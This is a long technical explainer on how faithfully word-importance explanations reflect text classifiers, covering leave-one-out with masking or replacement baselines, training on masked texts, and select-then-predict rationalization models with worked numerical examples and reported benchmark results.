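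They think the real problem is that people expect an explanation to reflect what the model learned from its data, but on unfamiliar text the output also depends on the random initial weights and training settings. They call such explanations "socially misaligned", Jacovi and Goldberg's term for explanations that convey a different kind of information than people expect.

Their example is a BERT classifier that learns the sentiment of single words. Replacing the only word with a mask symbol always gives the same input, which never occurred in training, so the training data did not determine the classifier's output for it. Suppose the classifier outputs 0.95 for "good". If it outputs 0.9 for the mask symbol, the score for "good" is 0.95 − 0.9 = 0.05. If another training run gives 0.1 for the mask symbol, the score is 0.85, although both classifiers learned the same thing about the word. Each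 score is correct for its own network, but the difference between them is due to chance in training.

### Models that stay confident on nonsense

In *Pathologies of Neural Models Make Interpretations Difficult*, Feng, Wallace and colleagues (2018) repeatedly deleted the least important word from an input as long as the prediction stayed the same. To save time, they estimated importance from gradients, which measure how the output responds to tiny changes in each word's vector. They report that this method selected the same words as actual deletions.

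"Pathologies of Neural Models Make Interpretations Difficult" tests a model that answers questions about a paragraph. Asked "What did Tesla spend Astor's money on?", the model correctly answered "Colorado Springs experiments" with a confidence of 0.78. It gave the same answer with a confidence of 0.91 when the question was cut to the single word "did" and the paragraph was left intact. On average, questions in this dataset could be cut to 2.3 words without changing the model's answer. For a model that judges whether one sentence follows from another, the second sentence could be cut to an average of 1.5 words.

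People were less accurate when they saw only the remaining words. Their score on the reading-comprehension questions fell from 80.6 to 31.7. On sentence pairs where the second sentence follows from the first, their accuracy fell from 76.4 to 27.7 percent, but it hardly changed on neutral pairs (55.4 to 52.7 percent). When asked to choose between these shortened inputs and randomly shortened versions of the same length, they split roughly evenly.

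Most of these leftovers are far shorter than anything leave-one-out produces, but sometimes the first deletion makes a question meaningless. In one passage, the Panthers practiced at San Jose State and the Broncos at Stanford, and the question is "Where did the Broncos practice for the Super Bowl?" Without "Broncos", the question could be about either team, but the model still predicted "Stanford University" with about the same confidence, so "Broncos" gets a score of about 0.

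Feng and colleagues argue that this exposes a fault in the model rather than in leave-one-out, because the model did treat the word as unimportant. They are right if we want to know whether the model needed the word to reach its answer. But deleting the word doesn't show whether the model would have answered differently about the Panthers, which someone checking whether it had understood the question would want to know.

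The example also contradicts what Kim and colleagues expect, which is that unfamiliar text will lower the model's confidence and make unimportant words look important. Here confidence stays high, so a word that ought to matter looks unimportant. Since the error can raise or lower a word's apparent importance, discounting all the scores a little can't correct for it.

Models may be confident on leftover words for two reasons. Feng and colleagues mainly blame training that never teaches a model to be uncertain about meaningless input. The model may also have learned shortcuts from its data, which they acknowledge can happen in the sentence-pair dataset, where the second sentence alone is often enough to predict the label. One of their results fits the shortcut explanation rather well. When they gave leftovers from one sentence-pair model to a model with a different design, it made the same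 prediction 81.3 percent of the time. Two models would not agree so often if their random initial weights determined their outputs on such text. At least some of this behavior probably comes from the data, and explanations are working as intended when they reveal it.

### Filling the gap with likely words

Harbecke and Alt and Kim and colleagues independently proposed replacing the word instead of deleting it. A language model such as BERT reads the rest of the text and gives a likelihood for every word that could fill the gap. The classifier then runs on each completed text, and the average of its outputs, weighted by likelihood, stands in for the output without the word:

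f(x without token i) = Σ_w p(w | rest of the text) × f(x with w in place of token i)

where the sum runs over all words w in the vocabulary, including the original one. Harbecke and Alt subtract this average from f(x). Kim and colleagues, who call their method input marginalization, take the difference in log-odds.

In "It's also, clearly, great fun.", replacing the second comma with "not" lowers the probability of "positive" from 0.979 to 0.457. But BERT gives "not" a likelihood of only 0.002 in that position, so this replacement lowers the average probability by about 0.001. The method thus removes most of the comma's spurious importance.

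The average can hide a lot of variation. Harbecke and Alt applied the method to "forced, familiar and thoroughly condescending", which their classifier correctly labeled negative. Deletion and the unknown-word symbol gave "forced" little importance, while replacement gave it a lot. When BERT's suggestion was "cold" or "old", the probability of "negative" stayed at 1. With "beautiful" it fell to 0.00014, so the classifier apparently classifies "beautiful, familiar and thoroughly condescending" as positive. For this reason, Harbecke and Alt also report the standard deviation of the outputs, which shows how sensitive the classifier is to the choice of word at that position.

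Replacement often gives different explanations from deletion. The average correlation between their scores was 0.60 for judging sentence pairs, 0.52 for film reviews and 0.25 for judging grammar. The low figure for grammar makes sense, since deleting a word can make an acceptable sentence unacceptable. These differences don't prove that replacement is more faithful, and Harbecke and Alt say that no general test exists for this.

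Kim and colleagues tested the rankings by replacing the top-ranked words one after another with words drawn from BERT's suggestions, up to 20 percent of the text. They measured the area under the curve of the predicted class's probability, where a lower value means the probability fell faster and the ranking was better. Across 700 film-review sentences, input marginalization reached 0.497, compared with 0.517 for the unknown-word symbol and 0.528 for the padding symbol. It also gave words that people had marked as neutral an average score of 0.053, compared with 0.175 for the padding symbol. They did not test plain deletion.

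The improvement requires much more computation. BERT's vocabulary has 30,522 tokens, and even after Kim and colleagues dropped candidates with a likelihood of 0.00001 or less, an average of 791 remained per position. A 20-token review would need nearly 16,000 forward passes, compared with 21 for ordinary leave-one-out.

The scores also depend on a second model, BERT. When Kim and colleagues trained BERT further on film reviews, the score of "film" in one review fell from 0.256 to 0.007 and the score of "movie" in another fell from 0.631 to 0.321, although the classifier had not changed. Presumably BERT had learned to assign these words a higher probability in film reviews.

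### Does replacement beat deletion?

Pham and colleagues reproduced Kim and colleagues' result and added plain deletion to the comparison. They ran the test in two versions, one that deletes the top-ranked words and one that replaces them with a language model's suggestions. Lower values are better.

| Data and language model | Version of the test | Input marginalization | Padding symbol | Unknown-word symbol | Deletion |
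|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2, BERT | deletes words | 0.473 | 0.437 | 0.446 | 0.424 |
| | replaces words | 0.492 | 0.497 | 0.505 | 0.507 |
| e-SNLI, BERT | deletes words | 0.391 | 0.280 | 0.374 | 0.251 |
| | replaces words | 0.282 | 0.324 | 0.364 | 0.333 |
| SST-2, RoBERTa | deletes words | 0.498 | 0.452 | 0.460 | 0.442 |
| | replaces words | 0.480 | 0.504 | 0.509 | 0.500 |

Deletion always scores better when the test deletes words, and input marginalization always scores better when the test replaces them. Because the test favors whichever method removes words the same way, Kim and colleagues' result is weak evidence about which method is more faithful. Pham and colleagues note that comprehensiveness and sufficiency have the same bias in principle.

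They therefore used four other measures, six in total across the three datasets, and found no evidence that replacing words works better than simply deleting them. Two involved retraining classifiers on film reviews without their top-ranked words, and the only statistically significant difference favored deletion. Deletion also agreed better overall with the words people had marked. On the long MultiRC texts, it found 29 percent of the marked words, while input marginalization found only 6 percent. However, such agreement is only weak evidence of faithfulness.

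The last measure checks whether an explanation depends on the classifier at all. Pham and colleagues gave the classifier's final layer random weights, which should change the explanation. On film reviews, 71 percent of the scores from deletion changed sign, but only 62 percent of those from input marginalization did.

Words that the language model can easily guess explain part of this insensitivity. In a review that calls a film "a good stepping stone" for its director, BERT gives "stepping" a likelihood of 0.979. Write p for this likelihood and m for the average output over the other candidates. The average over all candidates is then p × f(x) + (1 − p) × m, and subtracting it from f(x) gives

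score = (1 − p) × (f(x) − m)

With p = 0.979, "stepping" can't score more than 0.021 in probability, however heavily the classifier relies on it. For "hot" in "hot air balloons", where p is 0.9997, the limit is 0.0003. The limit is looser in log-odds when the classifier is very confident. For example, if f(x) is 0.979 and every other word in its place would bring the output to 0, "stepping" could score about 1 in log-odds. In Pham and colleagues' examples, however, the scores of such words stayed near zero across three sets of random weights.

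The problem affects many words. BERT guessed the missing word correctly 49 to 65 percent of the time, depending on the dataset, and gave those words an average likelihood of 0.81 to 0.86. Excluding the original word from the average would not help much, because when BERT gives that word nearly all the likelihood, the remaining candidates are implausible and the text becomes strange again.

Replacement can still be useful. It measures how much a word adds to what its context already implies, which is different from how much the classifier relies on the word. *Probabilistic Attribution For Large Language Models* (Shilpika, Graziani and colleagues, 2026) applies the idea to chatbots. It compares the probability of a response given the full prompt with its probability when one token of the prompt is unknown, using the chatbot's own probabilities instead of a second model's. It also reports the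 entropy at each position, which measures how hard the missing token is to guess. A low score at a position with low entropy may only mean that the token was predictable.

Replacing words instead of deleting them did help in one of Pham and colleagues' experiments. LIME normally deletes about half of the words in each altered copy of a text. Filling these gaps with BERT's suggestions slightly but consistently improved LIME's results in the retraining tests, though not its agreement with people. This fits the accuracy figures, since unfamiliar text is a bigger problem when many words are missing.

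### Training a classifier on texts with missing words

If the problem is that classifiers have never seen texts with missing words, the obvious remedy is to train them on such texts. Hase and colleagues add a second copy of every training text, with the same label, that keeps only a random 5, 10, 20 or 50 percent of the tokens. Feng and colleagues had earlier done roughly the opposite, training their models to be uncertain about the meaningless fragments left after words are removed. After this training, the shortest version of the Tesla question grew from "did" to "spend Astor money on?"

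Hase and colleagues first compared five ways of removing 20, 50 or 80 percent of the tokens from texts given to ordinary classifiers. The mask symbol and the attention mask reduced accuracy the least. On film reviews, deletion was up to 4.7 points worse than the attention mask for RoBERTa classifiers, and the zero vector was up to 10.5 points worse than the mask symbol for BERT classifiers. Replacement by a language model was often more than 10 points worse than the best method. This last result seems to contradict the case for replacement, but a language model that has to fill in half of a text has little context left and may write a different review.

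After the new training, accuracy on texts with missing words rose by up to 22.9 points, and the differences between the retested methods almost disappeared. Accuracy on full texts fell by an average of 0.7 points over six datasets. The training also changed explanation scores. On BoolQ, a dataset of yes-or-no questions, the best rationales from a random search scored 55.8 on comprehensiveness for ordinary classifiers and 31.6 for the retrained ones. Hase and colleagues conclude that high scores are easier to reach on unfamiliar text, because a search can usually find some odd set of remaining words that sends the probability to 0 or 1.

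Their training is not ideal for leave-one-out, which removes only one token, because every added text is missing at least half of its tokens. In *Faithfulness Measurable Masked Language Models*, Madsen, Reddy and Chandar (2024) draw a masking rate between 0 and 100 percent for each text in half of every training batch, and mask that share of its tokens at random. They leave the other half of the batch intact so that the classifier keeps its normal performance. On 16 datasets, they found no loss of performance on full texts. Training took up to about twice as long, however, and was sometimes unstable for the larger of their two models on artificial datasets.

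A statistical test checked whether masked texts had become familiar to the network by comparing its internal activity on them with its activity on data of a known kind. Only the new training made masked texts pass consistently. With every token masked, ordinary classifiers did worse than always guessing the most common class, while the retrained ones did about as well or better.

Madsen, Reddy and Chandar then compared several attribution methods by masking the top-ranked tokens step by step and measuring how much lower performance was than with random masking. On film reviews, the average gap was 51.6 points for leave-one-out, 31.8 for Integrated Gradients and 12.2 for a simple gradient. A search for the most damaging order of masking reached 56.4. On an artificial question-answering dataset, however, leave-one-out and Integrated Gradients were nearly equal, at 40.2 and 40.3.

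These results are encouraging for leave-one-out, but the test favors it in two ways. It masks words just as leave-one-out does, which is the bias that Pham and colleagues found. It also recomputes the scores after every step, so repeated leave-one-out can find words that a single run misses. In the invented review, "superb" gets its full 0.4 once "brilliant" is gone. A user who sees only one set of scores doesn't get this benefit. Madsen, Reddy and Chandar also didn't compare faithfulness with and without their training, because they consider the test invalid for an ordinary classifier.

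For a model that nobody can retrain, such as a commercial one, Sridhar and colleagues offer a correction that takes less compute than retraining. They fit a simple linear adjustment to the model's logits so that its predictions on texts with missing words better match its predictions on full texts. This reduced missingness bias for Llama-3.1-8B on medical exam questions. On brain scans, it also improved the sufficiency of explanations from LIME and SHAP. But sufficiency is higher when a model keeps its prediction with parts of the input missing, and they trained the adjustment to produce that result, so the improvement is only weak evidence that the explanations became more faithful.

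### Steerling-8B and the conditions for a faithful score

These methods add masking while training a classifier for a particular task. Guide Labs uses masking from the start in training Steerling-8B, an 8-billion-parameter generative language model. It announced the model in February 2026 in *Steerling-8B* and described it fully in an August paper. In training, the model receives texts with anywhere from none to all of their tokens masked and learns to restore the missing ones. The mask symbol therefore comes to mean that a position holds no information. Most language models learn only to predict the next token and have no such symbol.

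In the August paper, Madsen and colleagues at Guide Labs define the attribution of an input token as the fall in an output token's logit when the mask symbol replaces the input token. This is leave-one-out with a familiar baseline. Their two conditions for faithfulness apply to a given set of changes to the input:

- **Agreement.** The change in output that the scores predict differs from the change actually observed by no more than a chosen tolerance ξ, that is, |observed change − predicted change| ≤ ξ.
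- **Validity.** The model's training covered inputs changed in this way.

Masking one token at a time meets both conditions exactly, because each score is the observed change in the model's output and the model was trained on many texts with masked tokens. This makes leave-one-out partly intrinsic, since the scores are computed after training but depend on a symbol whose meaning the model learned during training. For an ordinary classifier, the scores agree just as well with single deletions, but validity is doubtful because the classifier hasn't learned what the mask symbol means.

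In practice, Guide Labs computes input attributions with Integrated Gradients rather than leave-one-out. This method moves in small steps from the vector of the mask symbol to the vector of the actual token and adds up the gradients along the way, so the result is no longer guaranteed to equal the change that masking the token would cause. The paper argues that the path runs through states the model was trained on, which is true of its two ends. But the masking described in the paper never produces the vectors in between, such as one halfway between "superb" and the mask symbol, which represents neither.

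The paper shows that Steerling-8B comes within about 10 percent of the average benchmark performance of similar-sized models trained with 2 to 16 times as much computation, so a model that uses masking can still be reasonably capable. It offers less evidence about the input attributions, because the interpretability measures it tracks as models grow all concern "concepts", labeled topics inside the network, rather than input words.

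### What a familiar baseline leaves unsolved

Agreement depends on which changes are allowed. In the invented review, "brilliant" and "superb" each score zero, which correctly predicts that removing either word alone will not change the probability. Adding the two zeros predicts that removing both words will also change nothing, but the probability falls by 0.4. Training on masked texts cannot correct this error, because it comes from adding separate effects rather than from unfamiliar input.

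Predictable words also remain a problem when a classifier is trained on masked texts. A classifier that learns well from them should output the probability of each class given the remaining words. In theory, this equals the weighted average in the replacement formula, because the missing word could be any of the likely candidates. "Stepping" would then score close to 0 again, because "stone" makes it easy to predict.

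Training on masked text may even make such cases more common, because it rewards a classifier for inferring the missing words from the rest. For example, a résumé-screening program trained this way might infer from the name of a women's college that the masked word in "Member of ___ Chess Club" is "Woman's". Masking that word would then hardly change the program's recommendation, even if the recommendation depends heavily on gender.

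## Models that select words and then predict from them

A select-then-predict model has two networks. The selector picks some of the tokens, called the rationale, and the predictor classifies the text from those tokens alone. Because the predictor is trained only on such partial texts, the choice of absence baseline matters much less.

Lei, Barzilay and Jaakkola introduced this design for text in *Rationalizing Neural Predictions* (2016), where they called the selector a generator and the predictor an encoder. *Boosting Explainability through Selective Rationalization in Pre-trained Language Models* (2025) still trains both networks together on the error of predictions made from the selected tokens.

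### The selector, the mask and the cost

The model processes a text in three steps:

1. The selector reads the whole text and gives each token a probability of being kept.
2. A random draw with that probability decides whether to keep the token. The results form a binary mask z, with 1 for each kept token and 0 for each dropped one.
3. The predictor receives the kept tokens and outputs a prediction.

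In the simpler version, the draws are independent given the text. In the recurrent version, each probability also depends on the earlier draws, which makes it easier to select whole phrases and avoid picking the same word twice.

Nobody tells the selector which words to keep. The training data contains only texts and labels, and both networks learn to lower a single cost:

cost(z) = (prediction − label)² + λ1 × (number of tokens kept) + λ2 × (number of switches between kept and dropped)

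The first term is a squared error because Lei and colleagues predicted numerical ratings. Later classifiers mostly use the negative logarithm of the probability of the correct label. The second term keeps the rationale short, and the third favours unbroken phrases over scattered words. The developer chooses λ1 and λ2, which roughly determine how much text the model keeps.

Take the invented review "brilliant cast, superb script, dull ending" with the label "positive", which counts as 1. Suppose the predictor already follows the invented classifier's formula, and set λ1 to 0.01 and λ2 to 0.02. (In the experiment described below, Lei and colleagues also made λ2 twice λ1.)

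| Tokens kept | Prediction | Squared error | Length penalty | Switch penalty | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| brilliant | 0.9 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.02 | 0.04 |
| superb | 0.9 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.04 | 0.06 |
| brilliant, superb | 0.9 | 0.01 | 0.02 | 0.06 | 0.09 |
| the whole review | 0.7 | 0.09 | 0.06 | 0 | 0.15 |
| nothing | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | 0.25 |
| dull | 0.3 | 0.49 | 0.01 | 0.04 | 0.54 |

The best rationale is "brilliant" alone. It beats "superb" only because it comes first in the review, so selecting it requires one fewer switch between selected and unselected words. Selecting a second word of praise increases the penalty without improving the prediction, and selecting "dull" makes the prediction worse. Leave-one-out, by contrast, gave "dull" the only nonzero score on this review.

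### Learning through a random draw

Neural networks learn from gradients, which measure how the loss would respond to a tiny change in each parameter. This works for the predictor, but the mask blocks it for the selector. If the probability of keeping "brilliant" rises from 0.50 to 0.51, the mask drawn is nearly always the same, so the loss doesn't change, and when the mask does change, the loss jumps.

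The average cost over all possible masks changes smoothly with the probabilities. But while six words have only 64 masks, a 145-word review has more than 10^43, which is too many to compute the average directly.

Lei and colleagues estimated its gradient with a method in the style of REINFORCE, an algorithm from reinforcement learning. It rests on the identity

gradient of the average cost = average over sampled masks of [cost(z) × gradient of log p(z)]

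where p(z) is the probability that the selector gives to the mask z. The right side needs only a few sampled masks and their costs. In effect, the selector makes each sampled mask less likely, in proportion to its cost.

Here is one training step on the invented review. An untrained selector keeps every word with a probability of 0.5, which is a logit of 0. It samples two masks, {brilliant} with a cost of 0.04 and {dull} with a cost of 0.54. With independent draws, the gradient of log p(z) for a word's logit is 1 minus the keep probability if the mask keeps the word, and 0 minus that probability if it doesn't, so here it is +0.5 or −0.5. Averaging over the two samples gives

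- "brilliant": (0.04 × 0.5 − 0.54 × 0.5) / 2 = −0.125
- "dull": (−0.04 × 0.5 + 0.54 × 0.5) / 2 = +0.125
- each of the other four words: (−0.04 × 0.5 − 0.54 × 0.5) / 2 = −0.145

The logits move in the opposite direction to lower the cost. With a step size of 1, the probability of keeping "brilliant" rises to 0.531, and the probability of keeping "dull" falls to 0.469. But the probabilities for "cast" and the other three words rise to 0.536, more than for "brilliant", although neither sample included them. This happens because every cost is positive, so each sample raises the probability of keeping the words it left out.

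Such errors cancel out over many samples, but they make learning slow and erratic. A common remedy is to subtract the average cost, here 0.29, from each cost first. The probabilities for "brilliant" and "dull" then change exactly as before, and those for the other four words stay at 0.5. Lei and colleagues mention techniques for reducing this variance as a possible improvement.

The predictor learns in the same step, by ordinary gradients. From the first sample it learns to associate "brilliant" with a positive label, and from the second it learns to do the same with "dull". Other reviews will normally correct the association with "dull", but only if the selector keeps that word in them.

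The other usual remedy comes from Jang, Gu and Poole (2016), in *Categorical Reparameterization with Gumbel-Softmax*, who replaced the random draw with a smooth function of the logit and some separately drawn noise. For a choice between keeping and dropping a token, it is

s = 1 / (1 + e^(−(a + g)/τ))

where a is the logit for keeping the token and g is the noise, the difference between two draws from a distribution called Gumbel. The temperature τ controls how close s comes to 0 or 1.

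A soft value such as 0.69 would let part of every token through to the predictor. The straight-through version therefore rounds s to 0 or 1 for the predictor, but computes the gradient as if it had not been rounded. *Are Neural Nets Modular?* (2020) writes the mask value m as

m = [1(s > 0.5) − s]_stop + s

The term 1(s > 0.5) is 1 if s is above 0.5 and 0 otherwise, and "stop" means that the software treats the bracket as a constant when it computes gradients. As a result, m is exactly 0 or 1 but has the same gradient as s.

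Suppose a is 0 for "brilliant", the noise is 0.8 and τ is 1. Then s is 0.69, so the predictor receives the word, and the gradient of s with respect to a is s(1 − s)/τ = 0.21. This is multiplied by the gradient of the predictor's error with respect to m, which measures how the error would change if the word's vector shrank slightly. The product gives the selector a signal specific to "brilliant", whereas REINFORCE uses a single loss for the whole mask.

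The drawback is that the gradient is biased, because it is computed for a soft mask that the predictor never received. A lower temperature reduces the bias but, as *Beyond ReinMax* (2026) notes, increases the variance. When τ is 0.1, the same draw for "brilliant" has a gradient of only 0.003, while a borderline draw with s = 0.5 has a gradient of 2.5, so learning depends mostly on a few borderline words. In *Learn from A Rationalist*, Dai and Goebel (2026) start with a temperature of 5 and lower it to 0.1 during training.

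*Interpretable Neural Predictions with Differentiable Binary Variables* (2019) presents a third method, which samples mask values from HardKuma, a distribution designed so that it can produce exact zeros and ones and still allow gradients to pass through the sampling step. The training objective also lets the developer specify how much text to keep, instead of finding a suitable λ1 by trial and error.

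### The beer reviews

Lei and colleagues tested their model on 1.58 million beer reviews averaging 145 words each. Reviewers had rated each beer overall and separately for appearance, smell, palate and taste. For 994 of the reviews, people had marked which aspect each sentence was about. A model trained to predict the appearance rating should presumably pick words from the sentences about appearance, so they measured the share of selected words that came from those sentences.

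| Method | Appearance | Smell | Palate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear model (SVM) on words and word pairs | 38.3% | 21.6% | 24.9% |
| Attention | 80.6% | 88.4% | 65.3% |
| Selector with independent draws | 94.8% | 93.8% | 79.3% |
| Recurrent selector | 96.3% | 95.1% | 80.2% |

The recurrent selector kept 14 percent of the text for appearance, and the other three methods kept 13 percent. All four kept 7 percent for smell and palate. In one review, the rationale for a five-star appearance rating was "a very pleasant ruby red-amber color".

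These figures measure plausibility, since they compare the rationales with human marks. They are also lenient, because any word from the right sentence, even "the", counts.

The choice of training data helped too. Ratings of different aspects had an average correlation of 63.5 percent, so praise for a beer's smell predicted a good rating for its appearance. Lei and colleagues worried that this would confuse the model, so for each aspect they trained it on 80,000 to 90,000 reviews in which the ratings were less correlated. On the full data, a model might well have predicted appearance partly from words about smell, and faithful rationales would then have scored worse on this test.

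Lei and colleagues ran a second experiment that relied less on human marks, training the model to find similar questions on a forum for users of the Ubuntu operating system. They measured mean average precision, which is higher when the right questions rank higher. Searching with rationales that contained a third of the text scored 55.6, compared with 53.0 for full question bodies and 60.0 for titles. The selected words were therefore enough for the task, and using them alone worked slightly better than using the full body.

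### When training goes wrong

Later researchers found the design hard to train. In *Learning to Faithfully Rationalize by Construction*, Jain, Pinter and colleagues (2020) trained the model with five random seeds, which change only the random choices made during training. On sentences from film reviews, the classification score (F1, where 1 is perfect) ranged from 0.47 to 0.84. The researchers also had to search extensively for good values of λ1 and λ2, and to repeat the search whenever they wanted rationales of a different length. The model often ended up selecting the whole text or nothing.

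One cause is that each network depends on the other before either works well. The selector learns which words are useful from the predictor's errors, and the predictor learns only from the words the selector passes to it. Dai and Goebel call this a "chicken and egg" problem.

The two networks can also get stuck in a poor joint solution. *Understanding Interlocking Dynamics of Cooperative Rationalization* (2021) calls this interlocking and illustrates it with a text of two sentences, the first more informative than the second. The loss is 1 if the selector picks the first sentence and the predictor has learned to use it, and 2 if both networks have settled on the second. From that second state, the loss rises to 10 if only the selector switches to the first sentence, because the predictor has not learned to use it, and to 20 if only the predictor switches. Neither network can lower the loss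 by changing alone, so both stay with the less informative sentence.

The paper proves that this comes from the training objective itself. Let π be the probability of selecting the first sentence. For a fixed predictor, the average loss is

π × (loss on the first sentence) + (1 − π) × (loss on the second sentence)

which is a straight line in π. A predictor that always adapts fully to the selector follows the lowest of all such lines. The lowest of many straight lines can form a hill but never a valley between the two ends, so the low points are at π = 0 and π = 1. Training that starts on the wrong side of the hill runs down to the wrong end.

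To provoke interlocking, the researchers first trained the predictor only on the opening sentence of each beer review, which is usually about appearance. They then trained both networks to predict the aroma or palate rating. They scored the rationales with F1, which combines the share of selected words that people had marked with the share of marked words that the model selected. After 20 rounds of this initial training, the aroma model chose the opening sentence in 80.5 percent of reviews, and its rationales had an F1 of 11.0. For palate, F1 fell to 5.5 after 10 rounds.

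In another test, they added a comma or a full stop to the start of each review, chosen so that it matched the label 80 percent of the time. The model for aroma then selected the opening sentence in 99.9 percent of reviews. The F1 of its rationales fell from 65.9 on unaltered reviews to 3.4, but its accuracy fell only from 84.2 percent to 83.3 percent, so checking accuracy alone would not have revealed the change. The rationales may still have been faithful to a predictor that relied on punctuation.

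Something similar can happen without any interference. In *FR*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2022) show a negative beer review for which the model's entire rationale is a hyphen. In their account, an untrained selector happened to pick hyphens in negative reviews, the predictor learned to associate them with that label, and training then reinforced the selector's choice. This is close to encoding, discussed in the next section, in which the selector's choice of tokens reveals the answer. They also found that the predictor learns faster than the selector. Rationales were best when the predictor's learning rate was about a fifth of the selector's, presumably because the predictor then adapted more slowly to bad selections.

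### Adding a network

Several later designs keep the selector and predictor and add something to guide them. *Rethinking Cooperative Rationalization* adds a complement predictor, which learns to predict the label from the dropped words. The selector pays a penalty unless the complement predictor does worse than the main one by a margin h:

penalty = max(loss of predictor − loss of complement predictor + h, 0)

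Suppose both predictors follow the invented formula, the loss is the negative logarithm of the probability of "positive", and h is 1. If the selector keeps only "brilliant", the remaining words still give "positive" a probability of 0.7, and the penalty is 0.11 − 0.36 + 1 = 0.75. If it also keeps "superb", that probability drops to 0.3 and the penalty falls to zero. Adding the penalty therefore pushes the selector toward including both words of praise.

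On beer reviews with about 20 percent of the words selected, the complement predictor raised the share of human-marked words that the model selected from 80.0 to 85.2 percent. But when the reviews contained only sentences about appearance, a predictor trained on the dropped words was still right 73.2 percent of the time, compared with 74.6 percent under the original design, which means the selected words still left out much of the evidence.

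None of this trains the selector to pick "dull". *A Game Theoretic Approach to Class-wise Selective Rationalization* (Chang, Zhang and colleagues, 2019) introduces a method that produces a separate rationale for each class, which for the invented review might be {brilliant, superb} for "positive" and {dull} for "negative". To learn what supports "positive", one selector picks words from positive reviews and another picks words from negative reviews. A third network, the discriminator, learns to tell the two kinds of selection apart. The first selector learns to pick words that make this easier, while the second tries to make its selections look like the first's. The first selector therefore learns to pick words like "superb", which are rarer in negative reviews, rather than commas, which are just as common there.

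For a positive review of a beer's appearance, the model picked "two inches of frothy light brown head with excellent retention" as positive evidence and "really light body like water" as negative evidence. On Amazon book reviews, 72.2 percent of the words it selected as evidence against the true label were also marked that way in the reference annotations, but it found only 20.2 percent of the words marked that way. The rationales are also further from explaining a prediction, because the discriminator judges where a selection came from, and no predictor compares the positive evidence with the negative to classify the review.

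The 2021 interlocking paper proposes A2R, which adds a soft second predictor. The selector's output serves as keep probabilities for the ordinary predictor and as attention weights for the second, which receives the whole text. The selector learns from the second predictor's error plus a penalty for disagreement between the two predictors. Because the second predictor receives a little of every sentence, training can reveal that a neglected sentence is useful. After training, the developer discards the second predictor, so final predictions still come only from the selected words.

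A2R recovered from most of the deliberately bad starts. In the palate test with 10 misleading rounds, its F1 was 45.5, compared with 5.5 for the original. With 20 rounds, it did as badly as the original, with an F1 of 0.6. *Interlock-Free Multi-Aspect Rationalization for Text Classification* (2022) points out that A2R isn't guaranteed to escape interlocking and adds another parameter to tune.

### Sharing or separating the parts

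Liu and colleagues have the selector and predictor share an encoder, the network that turns text into internal representations. Each has only a small output layer of its own. The encoder processes the full text during selection and the rationale during prediction. The predictor therefore can't specialise in hyphens without also changing how the selector represents whole reviews, and both parts learn at the same speed.

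Both this paper and the one on A2R report F1 against human marks on beer reviews, but their results disagree.

| Experiment | Design | Appearance | Aroma | Palate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A2R paper, selecting sentences | Original | 72.8 | 65.9 | 51.0 |
| | A2R | 72.9 | 70.0 | 58.0 |
| Liu and colleagues, selecting tokens | Original | 72.3 | 58.1 | 65.5 |
| | A2R | 72.5 | 63.2 | 57.4 |
| | Shared encoder | 82.8 | 73.4 | 67.0 |

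A2R scored 7 points higher than the original design on palate in its own paper and 8 points lower in the other paper. The change from sentences to tokens may explain this reversal, but the reversal also suggests that differences of this size depend on the details of the setup. The shared encoder's lead on appearance and aroma is larger. The shared encoder also did best with the misleading start, scoring 52.9 on palate after 20 rounds, while the other two designs scored 0.6.

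Jain and colleagues instead separated the selector and the predictor completely. Their method, FRESH, trains an ordinary classifier on full texts and uses that classifier's attention weights or gradients to score the tokens. It then extracts the highest-scoring tokens, or the highest-scoring unbroken stretch of a fixed length, and trains a new classifier on the extracts alone. This avoids passing gradients through a random draw, and interlocking can't arise because the selection stays fixed while the final classifier learns.

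The first stage can use any scoring method, including leave-one-out. The scores don't have to be faithful to the first classifier, because the rationale is meant to explain the final classifier, whose only input is the rationale. Jain and colleagues compared classification F1 for the best version of each design, using BERT-type models throughout.

| Dataset (share of text kept) | Full text | Original design | FRESH |
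|---|---|---|---|
| Film-review sentences, SST (20%) | 0.90 | 0.74 | 0.81 |
| News topics (20%) | 0.94 | 0.92 | 0.91 |
| Reports of medical trials (10%) | 0.73 | 0.53 | 0.68 |
| Long film reviews (30%) | 0.95 | 0.87 | 0.94 |
| MultiRC, reading comprehension (20%) | 0.68 | 0.64 | 0.67 |

FRESH was clearly better on three of the five datasets and varied less between seeds. But the comparison may be somewhat unfair to the original design. That model tended to select everything or nothing, so Jain and colleagues cut its rationales to a fixed length at test time, and its predictor may therefore have received selections unlike those it was trained on.

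People also classified long film reviews from unbroken extracts, each nearly a third of the review. They were right 92 percent of the time with FRESH's extracts, 88 percent with the original design's and 84 percent with random ones. Even a random extract of that length is therefore usually enough to identify a long review's sentiment.

Jain and colleagues acknowledge that FRESH doesn't readily show why it selected a particular rationale or how the final classifier uses it. If the first classifier ranks "brilliant" highest because of some quirk, the final classifier has to predict from "brilliant", and the quirk stays hidden because the user never sees the first classifier.

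### Learning from a stronger model

Dai and Goebel's method, REKD, keeps joint training but gives the model a teacher. They first train a select-then-predict model based on a large network. A smaller one, the student, then learns to match the teacher's keep-or-drop choices and class probabilities while continuing to learn from the labels:

loss = α × (student's own loss) + (1 − α) × (0.5 × gap in selections + τ² × gap in predictions)

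The student's own loss is its prediction error plus a penalty for missing the target length. The gaps are Kullback–Leibler divergences, which measure how far one probability distribution is from another, and α is 0.3. The temperature τ falls during training, so the student first learns roughly which words the teacher tends to select and later learns to copy its definite selections.

They tested the method on IMDB film reviews, cut to 256 tokens, with rationales that made up about 10 percent of the text. The figures are accuracies averaged over ten runs.

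| Network | Full text | Rationale only | Rationale only, with teacher |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT Base (the teacher) | 91.4% | 91.2% | – |
| BERT Small | 88.9% | 88.1% | 90.6% |
| BERT Mini | 87.7% | 86.3% | 89.2% |

The smallest network lost the most accuracy when it had to select its own words, as the "chicken and egg" account predicts, though 1.4 points is not much. With a teacher, both students did better than the same networks reading the full text. The full-text networks had no teacher, so this doesn't mean a tenth of a review is more informative than the whole.

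Dai and Goebel ran further tests on images, using small patches in place of words, to find out what the students gained from the teacher. One small network reached an accuracy of 88.9 percent on its own and 96.8 percent with the full method. Copying only the teacher's selections gave 96.7 percent, while copying only its predictions gave 70.2 percent. At least on images, then, nearly all of the benefit came from copying the teacher's selections.

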